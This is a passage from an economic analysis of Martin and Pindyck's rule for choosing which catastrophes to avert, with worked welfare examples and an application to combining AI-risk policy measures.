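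In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Consumption starts at 1, and welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

| Society averts | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
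|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, so a project that costs 35% is worthwhile for each one considered alone. But averting one is better than averting both, because people would give up only 60% to avert both. Anyone who has already given up 40% would therefore give up only a third of what is left to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

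For a society that faces disasters repeatedly, Martin and Pindyck derive a rule for choosing the best set. For each project, B is its benefit and K its cost, both measured as proportional changes in welfare. The best set is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of all the (1 + K)s).

It follows that a further project is worth adding only if B/K is greater than 1 plus the benefits of the projects already chosen.

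Choosing the best project first and then adding others one at a time does not always produce the best set. In another of their examples, a large catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Averting only the large one scores 1.33, more than averting only a small one. Also averting one of the small ones raises the score to 1.39, but averting all three scores 1.37. The best choice is to avert only the two small ones, for a score of 1.41. After that, averting the large one would be worthwhile only if its B/K were at least 2.2, and it is 2.

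Testing each project separately still works if the projects are few and small compared with the economy, or if welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption. A cheap AI precaution worth many times its cost will usually clear the higher hurdle too. The rule matters more for projects that only just pass, or for spending on the scale that some economic models recommend, such as a tenth or more of GDP. The model is also hard to apply to extinction, because it assumes that consumption falls by some fraction and then continues. If a nuclear war might kill everyone anyway, averting extinction by AI is worth less, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's main model other dangers make averting each one worth more.

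They also prove that a project whose cost exceeds its benefit on its own never belongs in the best set. This result holds for projects against separate catastrophes, but it would wrongly exclude the licence and the tests. They treat related projects as one project, and an AI portfolio needs to be treated the same way.

Setting a separate threshold for each measure can approve too many measures that overlap and too few that depend on each other. Officials can instead compare the net benefit of whole combinations, but each combination needs an estimate of its joint efficacy. Three measures have eight combinations, including doing nothing, while seven have 128 and 20 have more than a million. They could reduce the work by first grouping measures that share an assumption or need each other to function, then comparing combinations within each group.
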